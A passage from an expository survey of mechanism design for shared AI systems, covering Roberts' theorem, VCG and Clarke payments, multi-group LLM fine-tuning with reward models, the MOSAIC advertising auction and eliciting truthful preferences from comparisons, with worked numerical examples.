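4. Suppose (4, 10) and (6, 7) rank equally. Going from one to the other gives Ann 2 more and Ben 3 less. By step 3, the same change from (6, 7) leads to another equally good list, (8, 4). All three satisfy 3 × Ann's value + 2 × Ben's value = 32. Equally good lists therefore lie on a straight line, and the lines for better and worse lists are parallel to it. Their slope gives the weights.

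The full proof also shows that the ranking has no sudden jumps and that a list that gives everyone more ranks higher, which rules out negative weights.

The third step fails for maximin, which ranks outcome a, with values (10, 6), above outcome b, with values (5, 20). If Ben's value for both outcomes falls by 2, maximin ranks b, now (5, 18), above a, now (10, 4). Ben would pay up to 14 to move from a to b in either case, so the operator can't tell from his willingness to pay which case applies.

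To extend the result to rules that favour some outcomes, Mishra and Sen set everyone's values to zero and see which outcome wins. They then raise everyone's value for a losing outcome by the same amount until it ties with the winner. That amount is the outcome's handicap, or negative bonus. Correcting for the handicaps makes the rule neutral, so the four steps apply.

Several researchers have looked for easier proofs of Roberts' theorem than the original, which Dobzinski and Nisan call "somewhat 'magical'" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* (2009). *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, 2009) gives one proof that keeps Roberts' main idea and another that builds on monotonicity but needs an extra assumption.

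### Choices between two outcomes

With only two outcomes, payments can support many more rules. Suppose B is in place and the firms propose C, which is worth 650 to them. If C replaced B, the hospital would lose 40, the schools would lose 10 and the firms would gain 630. The operator could adopt C because the total gain is positive, reject it because most stakeholders oppose it, or give each stakeholder a veto. With the right payments, honest reporting is a dominant strategy under all three rules. Carbajal and colleagues show that the operator can use almost any formula that combines the gains and losses, as long as a larger gain for someone never counts against the proposal.

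*Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* (Marchant and Mishra, 2015) finds that affine maximizers are again the only possible rules if the rule must also meet an independence condition.

The operator can also limit how much any stakeholder loses. Suppose it adopts C only if nobody loses more than 15. If the others' losses are within the limit, then for honest reporting, a stakeholder who would lose 14 must be content with C, while one who would lose 16 must prefer to block it. The stakeholder must therefore receive 15 more, or pay 15 less, under C than under B. The operator could pay each stakeholder 15 when it adopts C, or charge 15 to anyone who is alone in blocking it. With a limit of zero, every stakeholder has a veto and no money needs to change hands. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) studies mechanisms with voluntary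 participation and finds that the best of them form an infinite family based on unanimity.

This exception does not cover maximin or the guaranteed minimum of 10, since both failed in examples with only two outcomes. Both rules depend on how much a person has, whereas the limit on losses depends on how much a person gains or loses from the change.

Some decisions about AI systems have only two outcomes, such as whether to replace a deployed model with a new version. If an operator uses a series of two-way votes to choose among several versions, the theorem still applies, because the whole series is a rule with three or more outcomes. A stakeholder may then lie in an early vote to influence which versions are compared in later ones.

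### Limited values and settings on a line

Nobody's value for an AI system is unlimited, and when values are limited, payments can support some unusual rules. Mishra and Sen present an example by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu in which Ann and Ben value each of three options, a, b and c, at between 0 and 1. The rule picks the option with the highest total value after deducting 1.5 from a's total, except that it picks c whenever Ann values c at least 0.5 more than b and Ben values b at least 0.5 more than c. For example, if Ann values b at 0.2 and c at 0.8, and Ben values b at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the rule picks c, although b's total is 1.1 and c's is 0.9.

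This example uses VCG payments with a cap. To move the choice from b to c, Ann pays an amount equal to Ben's loss, up to 0.5. Once she values c enough to pay 0.5, Ben can't pay to move the choice back to b. The deduction of 1.5 keeps a from winning in these cases. By Roberts' theorem, no such cap could work if values were unlimited.

This exception is of little use to an operator who wants to be fair, because the rule favours Ann over Ben and c over b. Mishra and Sen prove that if values can lie anywhere from zero up to some limit, and there are at least three outcomes, payments can support only one rule that treats all stakeholders alike and all outcomes alike, which is choosing the outcome with the highest total value. This result matters for Nash welfare because Nash welfare makes little sense with the negative values that Roberts' theorem requires.

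Preferences are *single-peaked* when they weaken with distance from a favourite along a line, as in the shared-assistant example. For these preferences, some rules that aren't affine maximizers also keep people honest, such as the middle-favourite rule. Mishra, Pramanik and Roy show in *Implementation in multidimensional domains with ordinal restrictions* that, when preferences are single-peaked, payments can support any deterministic rule that passes the price test.

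Maximin still fails when preferences are single-peaked. If a, b and a third outcome lie on a line in that order, and the third is worth 1 to both Ann and Ben, then all the preferences in the earlier example are single-peaked. The third outcome never wins, so the contradiction over Ben's prices remains. A single line also describes few AI systems well. Stakeholders who agree about caution may disagree about privacy or the length of answers, and a system's position on one question need not determine its position on the others.

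### Language models as outcomes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response, so choosing a model means choosing a probability distribution. If people care only about their average reward, their value for a model that gives two responses equally often must be halfway between their values for the two models that always give one response or the other. This violates the assumption in Roberts' theorem that people can assign any value to each model.

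This makes further rules possible, such as choosing at random among several affine maximizers with different weights. Honest reporting would be best whichever one was chosen, but the average result need not maximise any single weighted sum. Standard training objectives are affine maximizers over distributions, with the penalty for moving away from the starting model as a negative bonus.

For rules that choose among lotteries, comparing two reports at a time may not be enough. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, explain that the prices must also be consistent around any cycle of reports. In their example, a person has one of three sets of values for three outcomes, (0, 55, 70), (0, 60, 85) or (0, 40, 75). The rule picks outcome 1 for the first set, outcome 2 for the second and outcome 3 for the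 third. Every pair of reports passes the price test. But to keep reports honest, outcome 2 must cost at least 55 more than outcome 1, and outcome 3 at least 25 more than outcome 2. Outcome 3 must therefore cost at least 80 more than outcome 1, although a person with the third set of values it at only 75 more.

An operator who chooses from a fixed shortlist of trained models can avoid this complication. *Convex Choice* (2024) recounts a result by Michael Saks and Lan Yu for values that are weighted sums of known features. Suppose a rule picks from finitely many options, and any average of two possible sets of weights is also possible. Then passing the price test for pairs is enough to ensure that payments can support the rule.

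Payments can't make people report honestly under maximin even if the model can randomize between responses. Suppose it gives response b with probability q and response a otherwise, and Ann's and Ben's values are as in the first example. Maximin chooses the q that makes their average values equal. When Ben's values are 6 and 20, q is 4/19, or about 0.21. When they are 4 and 10, q is 6/11, or about 0.55, so Ben gets b less often when he wants it more. To keep him honest, the extra payment for the higher probability would have to be at least 4.7 in the first case and at most 2.0 in the second, and no payment meets both conditions. Adding payments therefore can't ensure honest reports under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for its worst-off labeler.

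Theories of RLHF usually assume that values are weighted sums of features. This assumption also allows rules that are not affine maximizers, such as the choice-by-choice votes of Wojtowicz and colleagues. Those votes keep people honest only if nobody cares about particular combinations of choices, but real stakeholders may. For example, a hospital might accept an assistant that remembers conversations or one that shares data with its maker, but not one that does both.

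Maximin fails even with two features. If response a contains one unit of the first feature and response b contains one unit of the second, Ben's weights are his values for a and b, so the example applies unchanged.

### Honesty on average

The operator could settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be best only on average. Each stakeholder must have correct beliefs about the others and expect them to be honest. A rule can then fail the price test for some of the others' reports if it makes up for this elsewhere. Suppose Ben values the alternative at 4 and b at 10, or the alternative at 6 and b at 20, and Ann has three equally likely sets of values. For one of Ann's sets, the rule gives Ben b only if he reports the lower values. For the other two, it gives him b only if he reports the higher values. If he is honest, his chance of getting b is 1/3 with the lower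 values and 2/3 with the higher ones. Charging him between 2 and 4.7 extra for reporting the higher values makes honesty best for him on average, although no payments could make it a dominant strategy under this rule.

Maximin fails this weaker test as well. If Ann values a at 10 and b at 5, maximin picks a when Ben's values for a and b are 6 and 20, but b when they are 4 and 10, even though he prefers b more strongly in the first case. Ties aside, no values of Ann's produce the opposite switch. So if there is some chance that hers are 10 and 5, Ben is less likely to get b when he wants it more. No payments can then make honesty his best choice on average, provided that his beliefs about Ann don't depend on his own values.

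A hospital, a group of schools and a group of firms that have worked together for years might have reasonable beliefs about one another, but thousands of anonymous labelers would not. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that honesty is a dominant strategy exactly when it is Bayesian incentive compatible for all possible beliefs, so an operator who doesn't know what people believe must meet the stronger requirement that honesty be a dominant strategy.

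### Protecting minorities and forbidding outcomes

In an affine maximizer, the operator can protect a group by giving it more weight. Suppose a change would benefit 90 people by 1 each and harm ten others by 5 each. The total rises by 40, so with equal weights the change goes ahead. If the ten have a weight of 2, their loss counts as 100 against a gain of 90, and the operator rejects the change. But the same weight lets the ten impose losses on everyone else. If a different change would benefit the ten by 5 each and harm the others by 1 each, the unweighted total falls by 40 but the weighted total rises by 10, so the change goes ahead.

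A bonus of 50 for the present system would block both changes and any other change whose net benefit was below 50, including one that helped everyone. Carbajal and colleagues suggest that a bonus can represent social concerns that the participants' values leave out, such as effects on outsiders or the welfare of future generations. For an AI system, it could represent risks to people who are not among the stakeholders.

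Neither tool sets a firm limit. If the operator gives C a bonus of −100, the firms still get it whenever it is worth more than 170 to them. To rule C out completely, the operator must take it off the list before asking for reports, which Nisan's definition of an affine maximizer explicitly allows. Removing C would also eliminate all payments, since the hospital and the schools pay only because C would win without them.

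The operator has to choose the weights, bonuses and permitted outcomes without using the reports. If the hospital could get C removed from the permitted outcomes by reporting a large enough loss, the rule would again be a guaranteed minimum, and the hospital would have a reason to exaggerate. For the same reason, an operator that gives extra weight to a minority, or uses weights to offset differences in wealth, needs evidence of who qualifies other than people's own claims.

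## Charging groups that train one language model together

With three settings to choose from, the operator can work out every VCG payment by adding up a few reports. When several groups train a language model together, there is no short list of possible models. The operator has to find the best one by training, and has to train again to find out which model the others would have had without a particular group. Researchers have tried charging for the finished model, for the next word of a text, for a label in the training data and for a single reply. Words and labels are easier to price, but they are further from what people care about.

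### Charging for words and labels

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction for advertisements that one model writes for several advertisers. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. Each advertiser has its own model and bids a single number. Under one of the rules they study, the operator averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids, and draws the next token from the average. In a demonstration with two advertisers, the text shifted smoothly from favouring one to favouring the other as their shares of the bids changed, with joint advertisements in between.

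The payment resembles Vickrey's second price. For a given random draw, an advertiser that bids above a threshold gets a token it wanted more of instead of one it wanted less of, and it pays the threshold amount. If it bids below the threshold, it pays nothing.

This auction assumes that the operator knows each advertiser's model, so advertisers can lie only in their bids. An advertiser could easily gain by misreporting its probability for a single token, although Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could usefully distort its token probabilities. If two advertisers bid the same amount, and one wants a token to have a probability of 60 per cent and the other 20 per cent, the average is 40 per cent. The first advertiser can raise the average to 60 per cent by claiming to want 100 per cent. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with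 an Application to Online Advertising*, also object that an advertiser might pay for most of a sentence and then lose the token that would have been its name.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed charging labelers for their labels. Each labeler divides 100 per cent among the possible answers to a question, and the operator pools the reports. Under one pooling rule, the operator takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100. If one labeler gives two answers 60 and 40 per cent and everyone else gives them 20 and 80, the pooled result is 33 and 67. The first labeler can change it to 60 and 40 by reporting about 87 and 13.

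To prevent this, Park and colleagues use a VCG payment. The operator chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from the labelers' opinions, and each labeler pays for the extra distance their report causes for the others. The operator can calculate this charge without training a model. However, the proof assumes that labelers care only about how far each pooled label is from their own opinion. A labeler who cares about the finished model may value a change in one label at far more or less than the charge. The distance measure must also match the pooling rule, so the payments work only for people whose dissatisfaction follows that measure. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that a company could deduct them from labelers' pay. Their experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, do not test the payments.

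### Charging for the finished model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, attach the charge to the finished model. They imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company then looks for the model θ with the highest

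w₁v₁(θ) + … + wₙvₙ(θ) − D(θ).

Here wᵢ is the reported size of group i, and vᵢ(θ) is the average reward that group i's reward model gives to θ's responses. D(θ) penalizes moving away from the initial model. A common choice is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Sun and colleagues require every reward model to use the same scale, so a group cannot gain influence by multiplying all its rewards by ten. In one version, no reward is negative and the highest is 1. But a group can still misreport how much it prefers some responses to others. If it likes some responses better than others and its true rewards are all above zero, it always gains by reporting a lower reward for its least favourite. The trained model then gives that response less often and the others more often. If the lowest reward is already zero, the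 group cannot do this, but Sun and colleagues show that some other lie is very likely to benefit it when the penalty is smooth enough.

Suppose a clinic and a bank, each counted as one member, train a model that can give a cautious or a permissive response. The initial model gives each response half the time. The clinic's rewards are 1 for the cautious response and 0.5 for the permissive one, and the bank's are 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of weight λ, each response's probability under the best model is its initial probability times e^(total reward/λ), rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The next table uses λ = 0.5.

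| Clinic's reported reward for the permissive response | Share of cautious responses | Clinic's true value | Charge | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 27% | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Without charges, the clinic gains 0.12 by lying. The charge in the table is

pᵢ = max S₋ᵢ(θ) − S₋ᵢ(θ*),

where θ* is the chosen model and S₋ᵢ is the company's objective without group i's rewards. The penalty stays in S₋ᵢ, because it works like the fixed bonuses of an affine maximizer. In the example, training for the bank alone would give it a reward of 0.88 at a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.72. When the clinic takes part honestly, the bank's reward minus the penalty is 0.68, so the clinic pays the difference of 0.04.

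The proof for Groves payments also applies here. Reporting both its reward model and its size honestly is a dominant strategy for each group, no charge is negative, and no honest group ends up with negative utility.

Sun and colleagues also simulated 100,000 random cases with five groups and ten possible outcomes. In each case, one group overstated the reward for its favourite outcome and understated the reward for its least favourite. When the exaggeration was very small, doubling it roughly doubled the group's gain before paying but roughly quadrupled its net loss after paying. A group therefore loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly, and the charges mainly deter large exaggerations.

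### Why the company cannot choose gentler charges

Holmström showed that Groves payments are the only solution when the range of possible preferences has no gaps. Group sizes do leave gaps, since a group can have three or four members but nothing in between. Sun and colleagues deal with these gaps by noting that a group that likes all responses equally has no effect on the model, whatever its size. To turn one report into any other, the rewards can change gradually until the group likes all responses equally, the size can then jump, and the rewards can change gradually to those of the other report.

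They use this path to prove that any payment that keeps groups honest differs from pᵢ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. The proof requires that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, which is true with a KL penalty.

The company cannot give a discount without paying some groups, because an indifferent group is already charged nothing. If the company instead adds a surcharge, it must make the surcharge almost zero for some reports by the other groups, or an honest group could end up worse off than if it got nothing and paid nothing.

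### What a reward point is worth

The common scale for rewards creates a problem that the theorems do not address. Honesty is best for the clinic only if one reward point is worth exactly one unit of money to it. If a point is worth three units, the clinic nets 3 × 0.63 − 0.04, or about 1.86, by being honest and 2.03 by reporting 0 for the permissive response, so it again gains more by lying.

The clinic could do even better, ending up with 2.09, by reporting its rewards honestly but claiming to have three members. The reported size is in effect a bid. If the company accepts it as a bid, the company will maximise value in money, and groups that can pay more will have more influence. If the company checks head counts instead, groups have no honest way to report how much a point is worth to them.

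Sun and colleagues do not ask groups for this exchange rate. In their experiments, they rescale the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They therefore assume, without measuring it, that a member of one group values going from the least to the most harmless result as much as a member of another group values going from the least to the most humorous.

### The experiments with Llama-2

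Sun and colleagues tested their payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in two tasks with two groups each. In the first, the model acted as an assistant, and one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In the second, it summarised Reddit posts, and one group cared about faithfulness and the other about the quality of the summary. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

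Sun and colleagues trained one model for each of the two rewards and blended the models' parameters in different proportions, because a full training run for every combination of reports would have taken a lot of compute. The mechanism then chose the best model from the resulting finite set.

The experiments tested two kinds of misreport. In the first, a group multiplied its reported size by α. In the second, it reported β times its own rewards plus (1 − β) times the other group's. An honest group uses α = 1 and β = 1. With β = 2, the group reports twice its own rewards minus the other group's, so it appears to dislike whatever the other group likes. Groups could gain from both kinds of lie when there were no charges, but honesty gave the highest utility in every case once charges were added.

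Sun and colleagues give exact figures for some further three-group simulations, which use scores from an earlier study. In one, groups of 3, 2 and 1 members cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows what happened when the first group misreported its size.

| Claimed size as a multiple of true size | Group's value | Charge | Left after paying | Total value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
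| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| 1 (honest) | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

The damage was greater with groups of 4, 5 and 3. When the first group claimed twice its size, its value rose from 1.05 to 3.54, but the total value fell by about a third, from 6.94 to 4.68. After its payment, the group's net value was −1.83, compared with 0.43 when it reported its true size. Claiming one and a half times its size changed nothing, because the same model was still chosen.

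These results show that simple lies can benefit the groups that tell them, and can do serious harm, with reward models of the kind that developers use. They are weaker evidence about the charges, because the theorem already guarantees that honesty is best when the operator picks the best model from a fixed list, as it does for the three settings of the shared assistant. The experiment therefore mainly confirms the arithmetic, and it involved no real groups or money.

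The guarantee also requires that the reports not affect which models are on the list. A company that used the same method would have to use the groups' reported reward models to train the models it blends. A group could then change the list by lying, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Errors in reading the reports

In practice, the company will not measure the groups' rewards exactly. It may, for example, have to estimate a group's value from a sample of responses. Sun and colleagues prove that if the rewards the company uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε for every response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε on average by misreporting its reward model.

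An error of ε per response changes the group's value for any trained model by at most wε. The company may therefore rate the best model too low by wε and a worse one too high by wε, so the model it picks can fall short of the best by at most 2wε. Since each group's utility is the total minus a constant, a group can gain at most 2wε by lying.

For a group of ten and an error of 0.05, the bound is 1 point, compared with the 10 points that the group could get at most from any model. The bound holds only if the error stays below ε for every response, including strange ones the reward model has never seen, and learned reward models can be far off on those. The bound also doesn't cover lies about the group's size, and it assumes the company finds the best model for the rewards it has read.

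### When training misses the best model

No training run is certain to find the best possible model, and VCG payments can fail to make honesty the best choice when the operator settles for a less than optimal one. In the shared-assistant example, suppose the operator starts from C and moves to a neighbouring setting only if the reported total rises by at least 10, much as a developer stops training when progress becomes slow. With honest reports, C has a total of 85 and B has 90, so the operator stays at C and the hospital gets nothing. If the hospital reports 50 for B instead of its true value of 40, the reported total for B is 100 and the operator moves there. The hospital still pays 35, as before, so it gains 5 by misreporting.

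Here the lie raises the true total from 85 to 90. VCG payments make every participant want the highest total, so when the operator's method fails to find it, participants have a reason to lie to correct the result. To do so, they must guess how the method works and what the others will report, which honest reporting was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nisan and Ronen's *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) proves that this problem affects essentially every reasonable approximation for *combinatorial auctions*, in which people bid on bundles of items, and for a wide class of cost-minimisation problems. It extends the result to affine maximizers, the family that includes Sun and colleagues' training rule. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show that one simple greedy method fails in the same way. They find other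 payments that restore honesty, but only for a restricted class of bidders.

As a remedy, Nisan and Ronen suggest letting participants improve the result openly. In the example, the hospital could report its true values and point out that B has a higher total than C. Groups that share a language model could similarly propose a better one, although few would have the means to train it.

The possible gain from lying is limited. Each participant's utility is the total minus a constant, so nobody can gain more than the operator's shortfall from the best total. In the example, the gain and the shortfall are both 5. But this limit depends on everyone's combined value. If 100 groups get equal value from a model and training reaches 99 per cent of the best total, the shortfall is about equal to one group's entire value from the model.

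### Two cheaper ways to calculate the charges

Even with perfect training, calculating exact charges takes an extra training run for each group. With ten groups, the company would need eleven runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid most of this extra work.

The first uses the intermediate versions of the model that developers usually save during training. In the formula, the company replaces the model trained without the clinic with the saved version that is best for the bank. This requires no extra training, and no charge can be negative, because the final model is one of the saved versions. But the clinic's report affects which versions exist, so the proof that honesty is best no longer holds. Sun and colleagues argue that this connection is too complicated for groups to exploit in practice.

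The example of the clinic and the bank suggests otherwise. If the clinic is honest, training lowers the share of cautious responses from 50 to 27 per cent, and each step is better for the bank. The final model is then the best saved version for the bank, so the clinic pays nothing. If the clinic reports a reward of 0 for the permissive response, the initial model is already the best one for the reported rewards. Training then leaves the model unchanged, so all the saved versions are the same and the clinic again pays nothing. It gains 0.12 by lying, as it would without charges, and it does not need to understand the training process to do so.

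The second shortcut is to train a model without the clinic but stop early. The clinic's report does not affect this model, so honesty remains the best choice, provided that the main training run finds the best model. However, the company may have to pay groups, because the final model can be better for the others than the unfinished one. If the company stops training for the bank when the share of cautious responses reaches 30 per cent, it owes an honest clinic 0.02. The clinic then ends up with 0.65 if it is honest and 0.59 if it lies, the same difference as with exact charges.

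Early stopping is the safer of the two shortcuts for a company that cares about honest reports, but it saves less computing and may cost money. Sun and colleagues tested neither shortcut in their experiments because the finite set of models let them calculate the charges exactly.

### Charging for one reply at a time

Soumalias and colleagues avoid the extra training runs by leaving the model as it is and choosing among its replies. They designed their mechanism, MOSAIC, for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answers. An operator could not retrain a model for every question and every set of advertisers, so MOSAIC works as follows:

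1. The operator generates a number of candidate replies to the user's question.
2. Each advertiser gives every candidate a reward, and the operator adds these up.
3. The operator gives each candidate a weight of e to the power of its total reward divided by τ. A higher τ favours the original model over the advertisers.
4. It corrects the weights for the way it produced the candidates, and then draws one reply at random in proportion to them.

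An ordinary chatbot rarely mentions brands, so the operator gets useful candidates by prompting the model to mention the advertisers. The correction accounts for the effect of this prompt. If the prompt makes a reply ten times as likely as it would be from the original model, the operator divides that reply's weight by ten. As the number of candidates grows, the probability of each reply approaches the probability that Sun and colleagues' objective would give with a KL penalty.

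With only a few candidates, the result may be far from that ideal, but honesty is still the best choice. MOSAIC uses payments based on a 1987 result by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet. Let qⱼ be the probability that the operator would draw candidate j if the advertiser reported zero for everything, and let rⱼ be the advertiser's reward for it. An honest advertiser's expected utility is

u = τ log(q₁e^(r₁/τ) + … + q_M e^(r_M/τ)),

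where M is the number of candidates. The charge is the advertiser's expected reward, according to its report, minus u.

For example, two candidates might be equally likely without the advertiser and have rewards of 1 and 0, with τ = 1. If the advertiser is honest, the operator draws the first candidate with 73 per cent probability. The charge is 0.11, and the advertiser keeps 0.62. If the advertiser claims a reward of 2 for the first candidate, the probability rises to 88 per cent, but the charge rises to 0.33 and the advertiser keeps only 0.55.

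Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because nobody can find the best distribution over all possible replies. But for a fixed list of candidates, their charge equals a Clarke payment, because the probabilities in step 4 exactly maximise the total reward minus a penalty for departing from the corrected starting weights. MOSAIC keeps advertisers honest because it solves this small problem exactly, while a training run only approximates the solution to a much larger one.

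The guarantee covers the rewards that advertisers give to a particular list of candidates, but not the short self-descriptions they supply for the prompt in step 1. Soumalias and colleagues want the descriptions to be factual and easy to check, but they also expect advertisers to optimise them, as websites do for search engines. The mechanism also assumes that each advertiser knows what a reply is worth to it. Soumalias and colleagues mention later work by Bergemann and colleagues on advertisers who also have private information about what the user wants.

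### Whether advertisers gain by taking part

MOSAIC guarantees participants less than Sun and colleagues' mechanism does. An advertiser that gives every candidate a reward of zero or more cannot end up below zero, and one that gives them all zero pays nothing. But an advertiser may give a negative reward to a reply that promotes a competitor, and it can then end up below zero even if it is honest, like the hospital in the earlier example when a permissive assistant did it real harm. Soumalias and colleagues call MOSAIC "almost" individually rational. They show that a full guarantee is impossible, since rewards can be negative without limit and no fixed refund would always be large enough. Still, with the same candidates, an honest advertiser never does worse than if it had reported zero for everything.

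The fixed part of the charge also affects who joins. Without it, every advertiser would have the same utility, equal to the value of the whole objective. A company selling internet security could then profit from joining an auction about music lessons, which would make the candidates worse for everyone. In the experiments, the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility was 0.8 with the fixed part and 0.4 without it.

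### How well MOSAIC works

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b-chat on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds. When the prompt mentioned the advertisers, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the researchers' estimate of the ideal result, and four did better than 20 from the original model. The advertisers gained on average, and the operator collected a large part of the value they received. About 20 candidates were also enough in tests with five and ten advertisers.

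Soumalias and colleagues could only estimate the ideal result, because they could not draw replies from the ideal distribution. They used the original model's probabilities for its own replies as a stand-in. Their finding that twenty candidates were enough therefore applies to these questions and models, and other uses may need more.

On a single graphics processor, generating one reply took 12 seconds and generating 20 took 60.5, about five times as long. An operator can cut the waiting time by generating the replies in parallel, but it still has to pay for the computing. Scoring them adds to the cost unless the operator can calculate the advertisers' rewards from simple formulas.

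The user is not a participant and reports no preferences. MOSAIC protects users only by staying close to the original model, and its replies were less likely under that model than ordinary replies. The operator can reduce this gap by raising τ, which gives the advertisers less influence.

The rewards in these experiments, like Sun and colleagues', were not in dollars. Soumalias and colleagues simulated each advertiser by instructing the model to advertise that company's product. An advertiser's reward for a reply was the logarithm of how many times more likely the instructed model was to give it than the original model. These rewards show which replies an advertiser prefers, but not how much a reply is worth to it. A company could train the same model whether its campaign was worth a thousand dollars or a million. MOSAIC can accept rewards in dollars, but then advertisers have to put a price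 on each candidate reply.

Soumalias and colleagues suggest using MOSAIC wherever several parties want to influence a model and it is reasonable to charge them. The hospital, the schools and the firms could share a single assistant and use their reward models to score 20 candidates for each reply. This would avoid the extra training runs, but every answer would cost several times as much to produce. For an assistant that answers millions of questions, the added cost could easily exceed that of training the model once more for each of the three.

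## What people and their AI agents report in practice

VCG requires each stakeholder to report a dollar value for every outcome, which means three values in the shared-assistant example. An operator using MOSAIC would need a value for each of 20 candidate replies, and one training a model would need a value for every model it might produce. People rarely know these values. They may also misunderstand the rules, leave the reporting to an AI agent, or lack information that another stakeholder has.

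### Learning values from comparisons

Most people find it easier to choose between two options than to put a price on either. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine such choices with VCG payments. Their main example is an electricity grid that sometimes needs households to adjust their heating or cooling. A household may not know what a colder bedroom costs it in dollars, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers. The planner who runs the scheme wants to get the help it needs at the lowest total cost to the households, and proceeds as follows:

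1. It describes every option by d features and chooses K questions for each household, using the pairs of options whose answers will reduce its uncertainty the most. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. It needs at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs, which the planner repeats because people don't always give the same answer.
2. It assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of the features and that a larger difference in cost makes the household's choice more predictable, following the same logistic curve as in RLHF. It then finds the weights that make the household's answers most probable.
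3. It treats these estimates as reports and picks the plan with the lowest total cost.
4. It pays each household what the others' costs would have been without its help, minus what they are with it.

In Landolt and colleagues' own formula for the fourth step, the planner calculates the first of these costs as if the missing household's help were still available free of charge. The payments would then never be positive, and households would lose by taking part. Their guarantee about participation therefore requires the version of the formula given here.

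Let ε be the largest error in the estimated cost difference between any two plans. A household can gain at most ε by answering dishonestly, for much the same reason that the groups in Sun and colleagues' setting can gain little by lying when the company misreads their reward models slightly. An honest household can lose at most ε by taking part. If all N households are honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about Nε. With high probability, ε is at most of the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes four times as many questions. The bound depends on the number of features but not on the number of possible plans.

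If the grid needs help repeatedly, the planner can alternate between asking households questions and using their answers, using them for longer each time as the estimates improve. While asking, it pays everyone a fixed amount that covers the highest possible cost, so answers don't affect what any household receives at that stage. The most that a household can gain by lying over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The limit on the average gain per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

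Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households with randomly generated costs. The true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5, and some households answered as if theirs were 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower. After 1,000 questions per household, a household that overstated its costs could gain up to 0.22 if the planner paid the estimated costs, but under VCG no household gained more than 0.03 by lying. The simulation confirms the theory for one kind of lie, but few real households would answer 1,000 questions about their heating.

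This method would be harder to use for the behaviour of an AI system, mainly because plain comparisons don't show how much money a preference is worth. Suppose the hospital's staff prefer A to B in 73 per cent of comparisons. In the logistic model, β measures how consistently they choose, and β multiplied by the difference in value between A and B is then 1. The difference could be $1,000 if the staff choose consistently or $10,000 if they choose carelessly. Landolt and colleagues assume in their main results that the planner knows β. An operator who wrongly assumed the same β for everyone would treat the stakeholders with the most consistent answers as if they had the most at stake.

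The operator can determine the scale by including prices in the questions. If the hospital is offered A with a bill or B for free, it will choose each equally often when the bill is $10,000, however careless its staff are. In an appendix, Landolt and colleagues suggest estimating β by offering the same option with two different payments and counting how often people choose the worse one. Few people would make that mistake, so questions with two different options are likely to be more informative. Ordinary RLHF data contains no prices, so an operator cannot calculate VCG payments in dollars from it. Priced questions work only if people are willing to put a price on what is at stake.

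The number of features is another obstacle. A household's discomfort may depend on a few rooms, but a hospital may care about hundreds of things that an assistant does. With 100 features, the design may call for 5,050 different pairs. Labelers also normally compare single replies, whereas VCG requires the value of a whole system. An operator can calculate that value by averaging over replies only if the hospital cares only about the average reply.

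### How people bid in experiments

Even people who know exactly what an outcome is worth to them often misreport it. For a single item, VCG is Vickrey's second-price auction. Researchers usually test it by assigning each participant a value for the item and paying the winner the difference between that value and the price. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects results from several such experiments. In one that Shengwu Li published in 2017, about half of the bids followed the dominant strategy of bidding the assigned value, and about 40 per cent were above it.

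Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) and Kawagoe and Mori (2001) also tested the pivotal mechanism on group decisions, and both studies found that many participants misreported their values. Large stakes don't necessarily prevent such errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites evidence that some applicants for US medical residencies misreport their rankings, although honest ranking is their best strategy.

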